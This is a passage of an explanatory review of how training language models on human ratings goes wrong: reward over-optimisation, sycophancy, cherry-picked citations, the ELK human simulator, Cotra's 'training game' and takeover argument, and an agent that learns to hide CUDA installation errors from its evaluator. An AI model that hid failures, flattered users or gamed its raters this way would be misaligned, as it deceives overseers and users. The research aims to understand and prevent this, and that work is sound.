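Approval-directed agents still have defenders, including at least one who thinks amplification would never work well. Their argument builds on a comparison the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. A machine that maximizes the number some formula returns could edit the formula to return a bigger number. But if it has to evaluate that plan with the current formula, the plan scores badly, because editing the formula achieves nothing that the current formula rewards. A machine could likewise evaluate a plan to mislead its overseer by what the overseer would think of the plan now, before being misled.

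In RLHF, the rater instead reads the finished answer, so a misleading answer has already affected them by the time they rate it. A borrower asked in advance whether a chatbot should leave out early repayment to make its answer tidier would presumably say no, but may well approve of the tidy answer when it arrives.

In the more recent defence, from 2026, the example of the better arrangement is human pride. Someone who admires an honest person, and is proud of being honest too, usually won't try to win that person's respect by faking honesty, even if they are sure they would get away with it. Imagining what that person would think of the plan is enough to put them off. If this account of pride is right, an intelligent mind can, at least some of the time, be guided by approval without trying to get it by cheating.

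A machine that works like this would be hard to build. A capable AI would consider billions of plans, far too many for people to review, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to judge them. The imitation could wrongly predict what the overseer would think, and the machine would then follow the error. The imitation would also be limited to the overseer's knowledge. If the machine was designing a new material and considered a physical effect that nobody had studied, the imitation could not usefully judge it. Christiano had illustrated this problem with chess. The 2026 defence leaves both problems unsolved.

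## 2019 to 2022: language models are trained on ratings, and small rating errors grow

In 2019 OpenAI applied the same kind of training to text, first to continuing passages from books in a chosen style and then to writing summaries. Raters can easily see that a robot hand is empty once the camera shows depth, but to check a summary they have to read the original, which takes time.

### Summaries that copied

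*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors chose between summaries up to 60,000 times for each kind of text. OpenAI told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

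Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the source supported 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries. For models trained on human-written summaries, the figures were only 8 and 19, often because the models swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. A rater who cared about truth therefore had good reason to prefer the copied summaries.

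That doesn't explain why the contractors also preferred the copies to summaries written by people, for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. A simple rule that copies the first three sentences beat the human summaries 97% and 89% of the time. The researchers suggested that contractors could work faster by mostly checking for copied sentences, which is very quick. On Reddit posts, the contractors' choices matched the researchers' only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and random guessing would give 25%. The researchers said only that the model "may be exploiting" a shortcut.

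This is the earliest language-model case in which raters seem to have rewarded ease of checking. The contractors probably undervalued a summary's main job, which is to pick out what matters and state it briefly. They weren't approving falsehoods, since copied sentences are mostly true.

In a follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers carefully, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. They gave simple copying low marks on Reddit posts, which fits the idea that the earlier contractors had been taking a shortcut. On news articles, though, they still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked these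 cases. Some of the 2019 preference for copying was therefore probably sound judgement about poor human summaries rather than haste.

### Pushing a reward model too far

With better labels, training on ratings worked well. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

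To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of policies against an earlier version of theirs, each with a different penalty for drifting from the starting model. They asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores were the ones people liked less. This is over-optimisation, in which raising a measured score too far reduces the quality it was meant to measure. The team saw the same effect with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, so it isn't limited to human ratings.

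The reward model overvalued length. Labellers made small edits to improve some summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

In this experiment, the reward model mispredicted what the raters would approve of, and they disliked the result when they saw it. But if raters themselves approve of a wrong answer, asking them again won't reveal the mistake.

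Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in much more detail. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and scored the resulting answers with the larger model. They called its scores "gold", but the scores are predictions of approval rather than measures of correctness.

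Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The stand-in's score, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d × (u − v × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (u − v × ln d)

The constants u and v differ between the two methods. Roughly, u sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and v sets how quickly the damage builds up. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = u/(2v) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. In best-of-N, d grows slowly with N because the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. That makes d about 1.8 for N = 64 and only 3.2 for N = 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

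Larger reward models had a smaller v, so their curves peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

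Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain why the curve turns down. Suppose the model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can write answers far longer than any the raters saw. The researchers had seen optimised models do this in other experiments.

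Collecting fresh ratings during training should help with such errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds v × d × ln k to the final gain, provided the constants stay the same from round to round. But fresh ratings only give the reward model more data about the raters. Gao and colleagues say their study's main limitation is that it leaves out the mismatch between ratings and what people want. Their examples include labellers who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and they cite the robot hand.

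Later work found the same shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score, so the judge was again a model. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest precedent, but notes that they didn't produce an explicit law for how the number of comparisons affects the result.

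### Sources chosen to convince

Another OpenAI project tried to make raters' judgements of facts more reliable. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and support its answers with quoted passages. Most of the raters had at least an undergraduate degree, and a comparison took them about ten minutes on average. They judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, so they didn't have to research the facts independently, which would have been difficult and subjective. The instructions ranked unsupported claims as the most important fault.

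Citations make an answer much easier to check, but a cited claim can still be false. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure rewards models for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. In the loan example, a quoted passage saying that lower rates mean cheaper loans would support the wrong answer. The researchers also worried that citations make answers look more authoritative, so users might rely on the answers too much.

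Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted whatever a question assumed. They chose one failure to illustrate this. When asked whether a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". This isn't strong evidence that the ratings caused the habit, because the model could have picked it up from GPT-3 or from the people whose browsing it first learned to imitate. The researchers expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and questions became harder or more subjective.

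The system's best version used best-of-N with N = 64. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. There was no sign at N = 64 that people had started to like the answers less. It is harder to say whether the chosen answers were also more often correct, because the team found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

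### What training on ratings improved

Both WebGPT and InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, still below human performance. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The improvement was just as large on questions that the benchmark's designers hadn't selected for fooling GPT-3. InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text.

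The ratings were not the only cause of these results, because both systems had also learned from human demonstrations and WebGPT could look things up. InstructGPT's training initially made it worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. The developers recovered much of the loss by mixing in more of the original kind of training. InstructGPT also still treated false premises in some instructions as true.

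Still, these are substantial gains on questions where people tend to hold false beliefs, and they are evidence against the claim that training on approval simply makes models less truthful. They don't show whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. Experiments on "U-Sophistry", meaning unintended improvement at convincing people of wrong answers, began testing that in 2024.

### A rater who is wrong 7% of the time

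Selecting for approval can improve accuracy at first and then ruin it, even if the reward model predicts approval perfectly. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 28% are plainly wrong and 2% are wrong but polished. The rater ranks polished wrong answers highest, then right answers, then plainly wrong ones.

This rater is good by most standards. Only 2 in 30 wrong answers are polished, so the rater makes a mistake in 7% of comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one.

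A best-of-N system that selects answers by this rater's ranking returns a polished wrong answer whenever the N draws include one. It returns a plainly wrong answer only if all N are plainly wrong. The chance of a right answer is therefore 0.98^N − 0.28^N. In the last column of the table, a plainly wrong answer scores 0, a right answer 1 and a polished wrong answer 2.

| Answers drawn (N) | Right | Plainly wrong | Wrong but polished | Average score |
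|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 92% | under 1% | 8% | 1.07 |
| 16 | 72% | almost 0% | 28% | 1.28 |
| 64 | 27% | almost 0% | 73% | 1.73 |

Accuracy is highest at three draws, and from 18 draws onwards it is lower than with no selection. The average score rises throughout, and would still rise if the scores were different but in the same order. A developer who had people compare the N = 64 answers with the N = 4 answers would conclude that the extra draws were worth the money, because the rater does prefer the N = 64 answers.

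The first few draws help because plainly wrong answers are common and the rater catches them. After that, nearly every selected answer is either right or polished, so further selection can only find the polished ones. An error rate of 7% on typical pairs is very little guide to this, because it was measured on a mix of answers unlike those now being selected.

The damage depends on the rater consistently preferring the polished answers. If the rater couldn't tell polished answers from right ones, and the system chose between them at random, accuracy would level off at 70/72, or about 97%. The example also doesn't show how often real models produce such answers, or whether real raters rank them so high.

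### When a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty scaled by β. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight, e^(reward/β), then divides by the average weight so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

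Take any trait an answer can have, such as being wrong, and let g be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. The trait's old share is the average of g over the starting model's answers. Its new share is the average of g × weight, divided by the average weight. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in share = [average of (g × weight) − average of g × average weight] / average weight

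The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and the weight. So a trait spreads exactly when it covaries with exponentiated reward among the answers the starting model already gives. If p is the trait's old share, the formula becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / average weight

A model that almost never or almost always shows the trait tends to change little unless the difference in weights is very large.

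Because the weights are exponential, a few answers can have a large effect. In the example above, at β = 1, a plainly wrong answer has a weight of 1, a right one 2.7 and a polished wrong one 7.4. The wrong answers average 1.4, so training favours the right ones and raises their share from 70% to 82%. At β = 0.25, the weights are 1, 55 and 2,981. Only one wrong answer in fifteen is polished, but the wrong answers now average 200, and the share of right answers falls from 70% to 39%. Training makes the model less accurate whenever β is below about 0.38.

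When optimisation is weak, there is a simpler test. For large β the weight is close to 1 + reward/β, and the change in share is then approximately

p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) / β

This is the mean-gap condition, under which a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. Wrong answers in the example average 0.13 and right answers average 1, so the condition correctly predicts that weak optimisation improves accuracy. It does not predict what happens under strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues make the same point, noting that rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

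They derive a matching result for best-of-N. If no two answers tie, the change in a trait's share is N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, the change depends increasingly on the answers at the very top of the ranking.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues study models' agreement with users' false beliefs. For example, a borrower might write, "The 6% loan is cheaper because the rate is lower, right?" The model might agree or correct the mistake. Training makes agreement more common if the agreeing replies carry more weight, and the paper traces this to the raters.

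For a pair made up of one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, let P be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of that preference, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal the agreeing reply's reward minus the correcting reply's. The average log-odds over all such pairs is therefore the mean reward gap, and weak optimisation increases agreement if that average is above zero.

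Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even if raters slightly favour it in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, which is encouraging if raters see such corrections.

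Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because an agreeing reply seems kinder, and cite evidence that human preference data lean towards agreement. They also suggest that a rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if this second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies.

The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as the Bradley–Terry formula allows, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. If raters' choices don't fit the formula, the result holds only when the raters' bias is large compared with the misfit. Real training stops short of the optimum, and reward models make errors of the kind Gao and colleagues studied. The theorem describes one cause of sycophancy, and real training could strengthen or mask its effect.

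Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct them, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The reward models scored the correcting replies higher on most prompts, but a failure rate of about a third is not reassuring for questions with known answers. Because the models were told whether to agree, the figure doesn't show how often they would agree without instructions.

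They then let a model answer without those instructions and applied best-of-N. As N increased, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Some link was expected, since reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. But the researchers had sorted the prompts using a different model's replies, so the gap in scores carried over from one model to another. It also predicted the direction of change well beyond the weak optimisation that the simple condition covers. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

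### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. When the user's belief is false, subtract an amount λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with it. This multiplies the weight of those replies by e^(−λ/β). To keep agreement at its original level, the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies have to be equal, which gives

λ = β × ln(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of correcting replies)

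If the logarithm is negative, agreement would fall without a penalty, so none is needed. Among policies that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model does, the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings. Since a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, the paper also derives a single value that holds agreement steady on average.

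To apply the penalty, developers need to know which users are mistaken, which means they already have something close to a gold label for those prompts. They also need an automatic way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief only by omission. Any such detector makes mistakes, and training could exploit them just as it exploits mistakes in a reward model. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they didn't test whether their own minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

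The penalty also controls only how often the trait occurs. Suppose developers in the polished-answer example could identify every wrong answer and applied the formula to wrongness at β = 0.25. Subtracting about 0.32 from the score of each wrong answer would return the share of wrong answers to its original 30%. But more than 99% of those wrong answers would be polished, compared with 7% before training, which would make them much more convincing.

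## 2021 to 2024: what goes wrong when the evaluator lacks the facts

Penalising a model for agreeing with false beliefs doesn't help when only the model has the information that shows they are false. For example, a chatbot may have found an early repayment charge in a bank's terms, while the rater sees only the chatbot's answer. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, asked how people could train a model to report information that only it has. It called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent knowledge is knowledge that a model uses internally but doesn't show in its output.

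### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but can't follow the system's plans, which operate the machinery in long, complicated sequences. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show for each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video it predicts they will rate highest.

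Some plans stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture. The video looks just as good either way, much as the robot hand seemed to hold the ball. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the system found ways around them.

The predictor's calculations must reflect the theft in some form, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So the researchers considered adding a reporter, a part that draws on those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer and hope that it stays honest in cases they can't judge.

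Training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's calculations into human terms, so if they place the diamond in the thief's bag, it answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator computes what a person looking at the video and the plan would believe and gives that as its answer, so after a convincing swap, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Ratings can't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because each training label is what a person believed. The simulator matches every label by construction, while the translator misses the labels that are wrong. If people label 1,000 cases and make ten mistakes, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990. If they make no mistakes, both match all 1,000.

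Gold labels can put the translator ahead of the simulator. If the trainers add 20 cases in which the video would fool a person but they know what happened, the translator gets 1,010 of the 1,020 labels right, while the simulator still gets 1,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could produce such labels by operating the vault, trying to fool the people watching, and then recording what really happened. But a reporter could also pass this test by simulating an unusually thorough observer, who checks for each of the hundred software weaknesses an operator might have used. That reporter would still be wrong about a plan that no person could understand.

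The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which received an honourable mention in a contest for solutions. Suppose two situations look identical on camera, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other it has been stolen and the camera hacked. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ, though those answers could still be wrong.

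Christiano and colleagues rejected a training method as soon as they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. They therefore showed that training on ratings could produce a human simulator, but gave little indication of how often it would. They mostly set labelling mistakes aside because they thought trainers could probably remove nearly all of them from the easy cases.

### Anticipating the raters

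Rating mistakes are central to Cotra's argument in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagined a company training a very capable model on many kinds of task, largely through human ratings, and argued that predictable errors in those ratings would reward the model for learning how its raters think.

A model can't anticipate raters' errors if they are random. But if raters are always wrong about the same 5% of questions, a model that tells the truth gets approval 95% of the time, while a model that knows the raters' opinions can get it every time. Cotra points out that an honest model can at best match the approval such a model gets. Hiring raters who are wrong about only 1% of questions narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

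Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training the model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. Modern raters have their own mistaken beliefs, and they tend to underrate harms that are rare or spread over many people. A model managing a supply chain could therefore gain approval by making it run cheaply from day to day, even if one serious shortage would then bring it to a halt. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", because the model tries to look as good as possible to its raters and ignores what they intended whenever doing so earns more reward.

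In the *Appendices* to the essay, she considers several remedies. Better-informed people could rate how the model treats less-informed ones. For example, twelve-year-olds could judge its honesty towards nine-year-olds, and so on with older groups. She thinks a capable model would work out who the best-informed available raters were and try to please them. Asking the model to justify its answers should work well in mathematics, where a proof is easy to check, but less well in economics or policy, where persuasive arguments are often wrong. Using raters with opposing biases might partly cancel out those biases, particularly if the model can't tell who is rating it, though nearly everyone responds to flattery.

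Cotra went on to argue that such a model would probably seize control from people if companies raced ahead with only basic precautions. That conclusion needs further assumptions about how powerful the model becomes and what its goals are. Her point about ratings holds without them. However, a model can learn something other than what its training rewards, and the best replies to Cotra focus on that difference.

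One reply is that honesty may generalise from cases people can check. Raters are right about most easy questions, so training mostly reinforces true answers. Telling the truth also uses what the model has already worked out, whereas predicting a rater's opinion takes extra work that increases its reward only on the few questions where the rater is wrong. Christiano and colleagues also found this plausible, at least at first sight. InstructGPT offers mild support. A model that simulated people's beliefs might repeat popular misconceptions, but training on ratings made InstructGPT repeat them less often. However, its raters may not have held those misconceptions.

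Cotra was unconvinced because she thought it risky to assume that training could produce an extremely capable model yet reliably miss a strategy that earns more reward. She said she would find the reply more convincing if researchers could repeatedly predict when a model will fail to use an ability that training rewards. For instance, they might predict that a model that can recognise red, and is rewarded for approaching red objects, will go to purple ones instead. This test is demanding and rather indirect. Researchers could also train a model only on cases that raters can judge, then use gold labels to score it on cases where raters would be wrong.

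Another reply is that a model may never learn about its raters in detail. Cotra's argument requires situational awareness, which includes the model understanding that people are training it and how they do it. She acknowledged that the models of 2022 had too little of this awareness to play the training game. For example, GPT-3 could state that OpenAI had trained it but could not consistently predict text describing its own design. She expected later models to learn much more, since ratings reveal what raters notice and believe, and companies want assistants that understand people.

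Without such a picture of the rater, a model couldn't tailor an answer to that person's politics, but it could still benefit from errors that most raters share. Flattery doesn't require knowledge of the individual, and neither did the robot hand's trick. This reply weakens the claim that models will deliberately anticipate their raters, but it does less to address the worry that training reinforces answers that raters mistakenly approve.

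### What the evaluator believes and what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Emmons and colleagues (2024) put the problem of missing facts into mathematical form. Let s be everything that happens while an AI system does a task, and let G(s) be the true return, which is the total value of those events to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only O(s), such as a log of the system's work, and several different histories may produce the same log. The evaluator gives each possible history s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)) and judges the log by the average:

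believed return of s = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A standard reward model is trained as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the return the evaluator believes was achieved instead of the true return, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Training then favours the policy with the highest believed return on average.

The evaluator overestimates a history if its believed return is above its true return, and underestimates it if the believed return is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to a reference policy, which they take to be one that is truly best:

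- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimate is larger and the believed return is higher. The policy makes things look better than they are.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimate is smaller but the true return is lower. The policy pays a real cost to look good.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive. To illustrate overjustification, the researchers describe a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor learns more about what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

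### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use the chip for general computing. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by adding an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further amount, set at 1 point in the main tests. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

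Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log mentioning only the drivers thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator averages that with the innocent explanation, worth 1, and estimates −2. Hiding the failure therefore lowers the true value by one point while raising the evaluator's estimate by two.

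The table gives average returns for this case and for one where CUDA rarely installs and the evaluator is much more suspicious.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Believed return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
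| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and report any errors. But hiding the errors looks better to the evaluator, so training on the evaluator's ratings teaches the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and here the evaluator overestimates the agent's performance by an average of 1.5 points. Installing CUDA without hiding errors looks better only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that the agent has hidden a failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

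When the next installation has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious evaluator would take the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway and report the likely errors, which shows the evaluator that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

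When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, the agent does not learn to stop, however suspicious the evaluator is. Stopping always leaves the log that raises suspicion, while trying with errors hidden leaves that log only if the attempt fails.

A similar problem arises in a variation with NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. A successful installation normally leaves no message, and the agent can prove that it succeeded only by producing a long log, which loses the evaluator a point. With a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, training teaches the agent to skip the installation and leave no message. Below 30%, training teaches it to produce the long log, so no level of trust leads it to install NumPy quietly.

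Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The agents changed their behaviour where the formulas predicted, except at four settings in the NumPy example. Since no people took part, the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how real raters would read such a log.

### What the theorem assumes

The paper's theorem compares a policy that looks best to the evaluator with one that is truly best. If neither is best by the other standard, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof needs only one identity, which holds on average for any policy:

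believed return − true return = overestimate − underestimate

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the believed return and lowers the true return, so the left side grows. This means either the overestimate has increased or the underestimate has shrunk. In the table, the left side grows from 0 to 1.5 at 50% success because an overestimate appears, and from −5.4 to 0 at 10% success because an underestimate disappears.

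The same identity applies when raters only accept or reject answers, if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The average overestimate is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted.

The theorem describes how ratings fail when they favour the wrong policy, but it doesn't predict how often they will. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, who can average over every possible history and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to believed returns. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic but optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

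The evaluator's beliefs can be sensible or foolish, but the evaluator doesn't adjust them to the particular policy being judged. If the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, the believed return would, on average, equal the true return. For example, an evaluator who knew that this agent always hid its errors would give it no credit for a clean log.

The analysis also assumes that observations depend only on what happened, not on what the system says about it. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that loses someone's savings and reports a profit, and a chatbot's wrong answer is more like that false report than like an installation log. The analysis doesn't cover cases where the reward model lacks facts that people have either, as in a later experiment whose reward model was not given the story it was judging.

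### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues propose a different way to infer rewards from ratings. If developers know what the evaluator sees and what they would infer from it, they can look for reward values that explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs, and then train the policy on those values. An evaluator's approval of a log that mentions only the drivers would then count as a judgement about several possibilities, including a hidden failure.

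Training with a model of the evaluator's beliefs can fail even if that model is exactly right. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely and values each success at 10. An evaluator who valued a success with errors reported at 0 and one with errors suppressed at 20 would make the same choices, because the average is still 10. But if the reward model learned those values, at a 50% success rate it would score hiding errors at 8 and reporting them at −1.5, and the agent would again learn to hide its failures.

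In general, the ratings can't rule out a change in values if it averages to zero over what the evaluator might infer from each observation and could result from assigning a value to each state and adding these up. In the NumPy example, the second condition excludes every change that meets the first, so the ratings are enough to recover the true return.

The researchers tried the repair on four cases in which ordinary training chose the wrong policy, and it found the right one in three. It failed in the CUDA case where the success rate was 50%. It worked in the case where the rate was 10%, but the same ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the result to luck. In another example, some of the values consistent with the ratings lead to even worse policies than ordinary training does. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small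 errors in the learned values.

Outside such small examples, developers don't know raters' beliefs in this detail, and those beliefs vary between people. An evaluator reading a log also doesn't form beliefs about every file on the computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs only about the features that matter to the evaluator. Developers could also pay for full information in some evaluations and combine these with cheaper, partial ones. They could also let the evaluator question the model about what happened, but this would help only if the answers came from a direct translator and not a human simulator.

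## From 2022: which features of an answer raters reward

Developers need to know what raters respond to before they can correct for raters' mistakes. Researchers have studied this using records of people's choices and experiments that vary one feature of an answer at a time. Much of this work started with sycophancy, which Perez and colleagues (2022) first measured in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used multiple-choice questions in which an invented user first describes their own views. Models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views, and larger models did so more often.

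*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic requests. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 wrongly admitted a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%. All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers also examined that feedback.

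### What 15,000 choices rewarded

They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. For each feature, φ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers then fitted

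P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores calculated from named features. Each α measures how much the raters rewarded one feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out sample, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature had a large effect. If two answers differed in only one feature, that feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56% at most. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. Small effects combine, so an answer with four features worth six points each would have a 72% chance of being preferred. A true answer can therefore lose to one that is more agreeable,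 more assertive and better written, even when raters reward truth.

GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, without an answer key, so these figures don't show how often the crowdworkers chose something false. Agreeing with the user is also often the right thing to do. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before grading how far the answers agreed with it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

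| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

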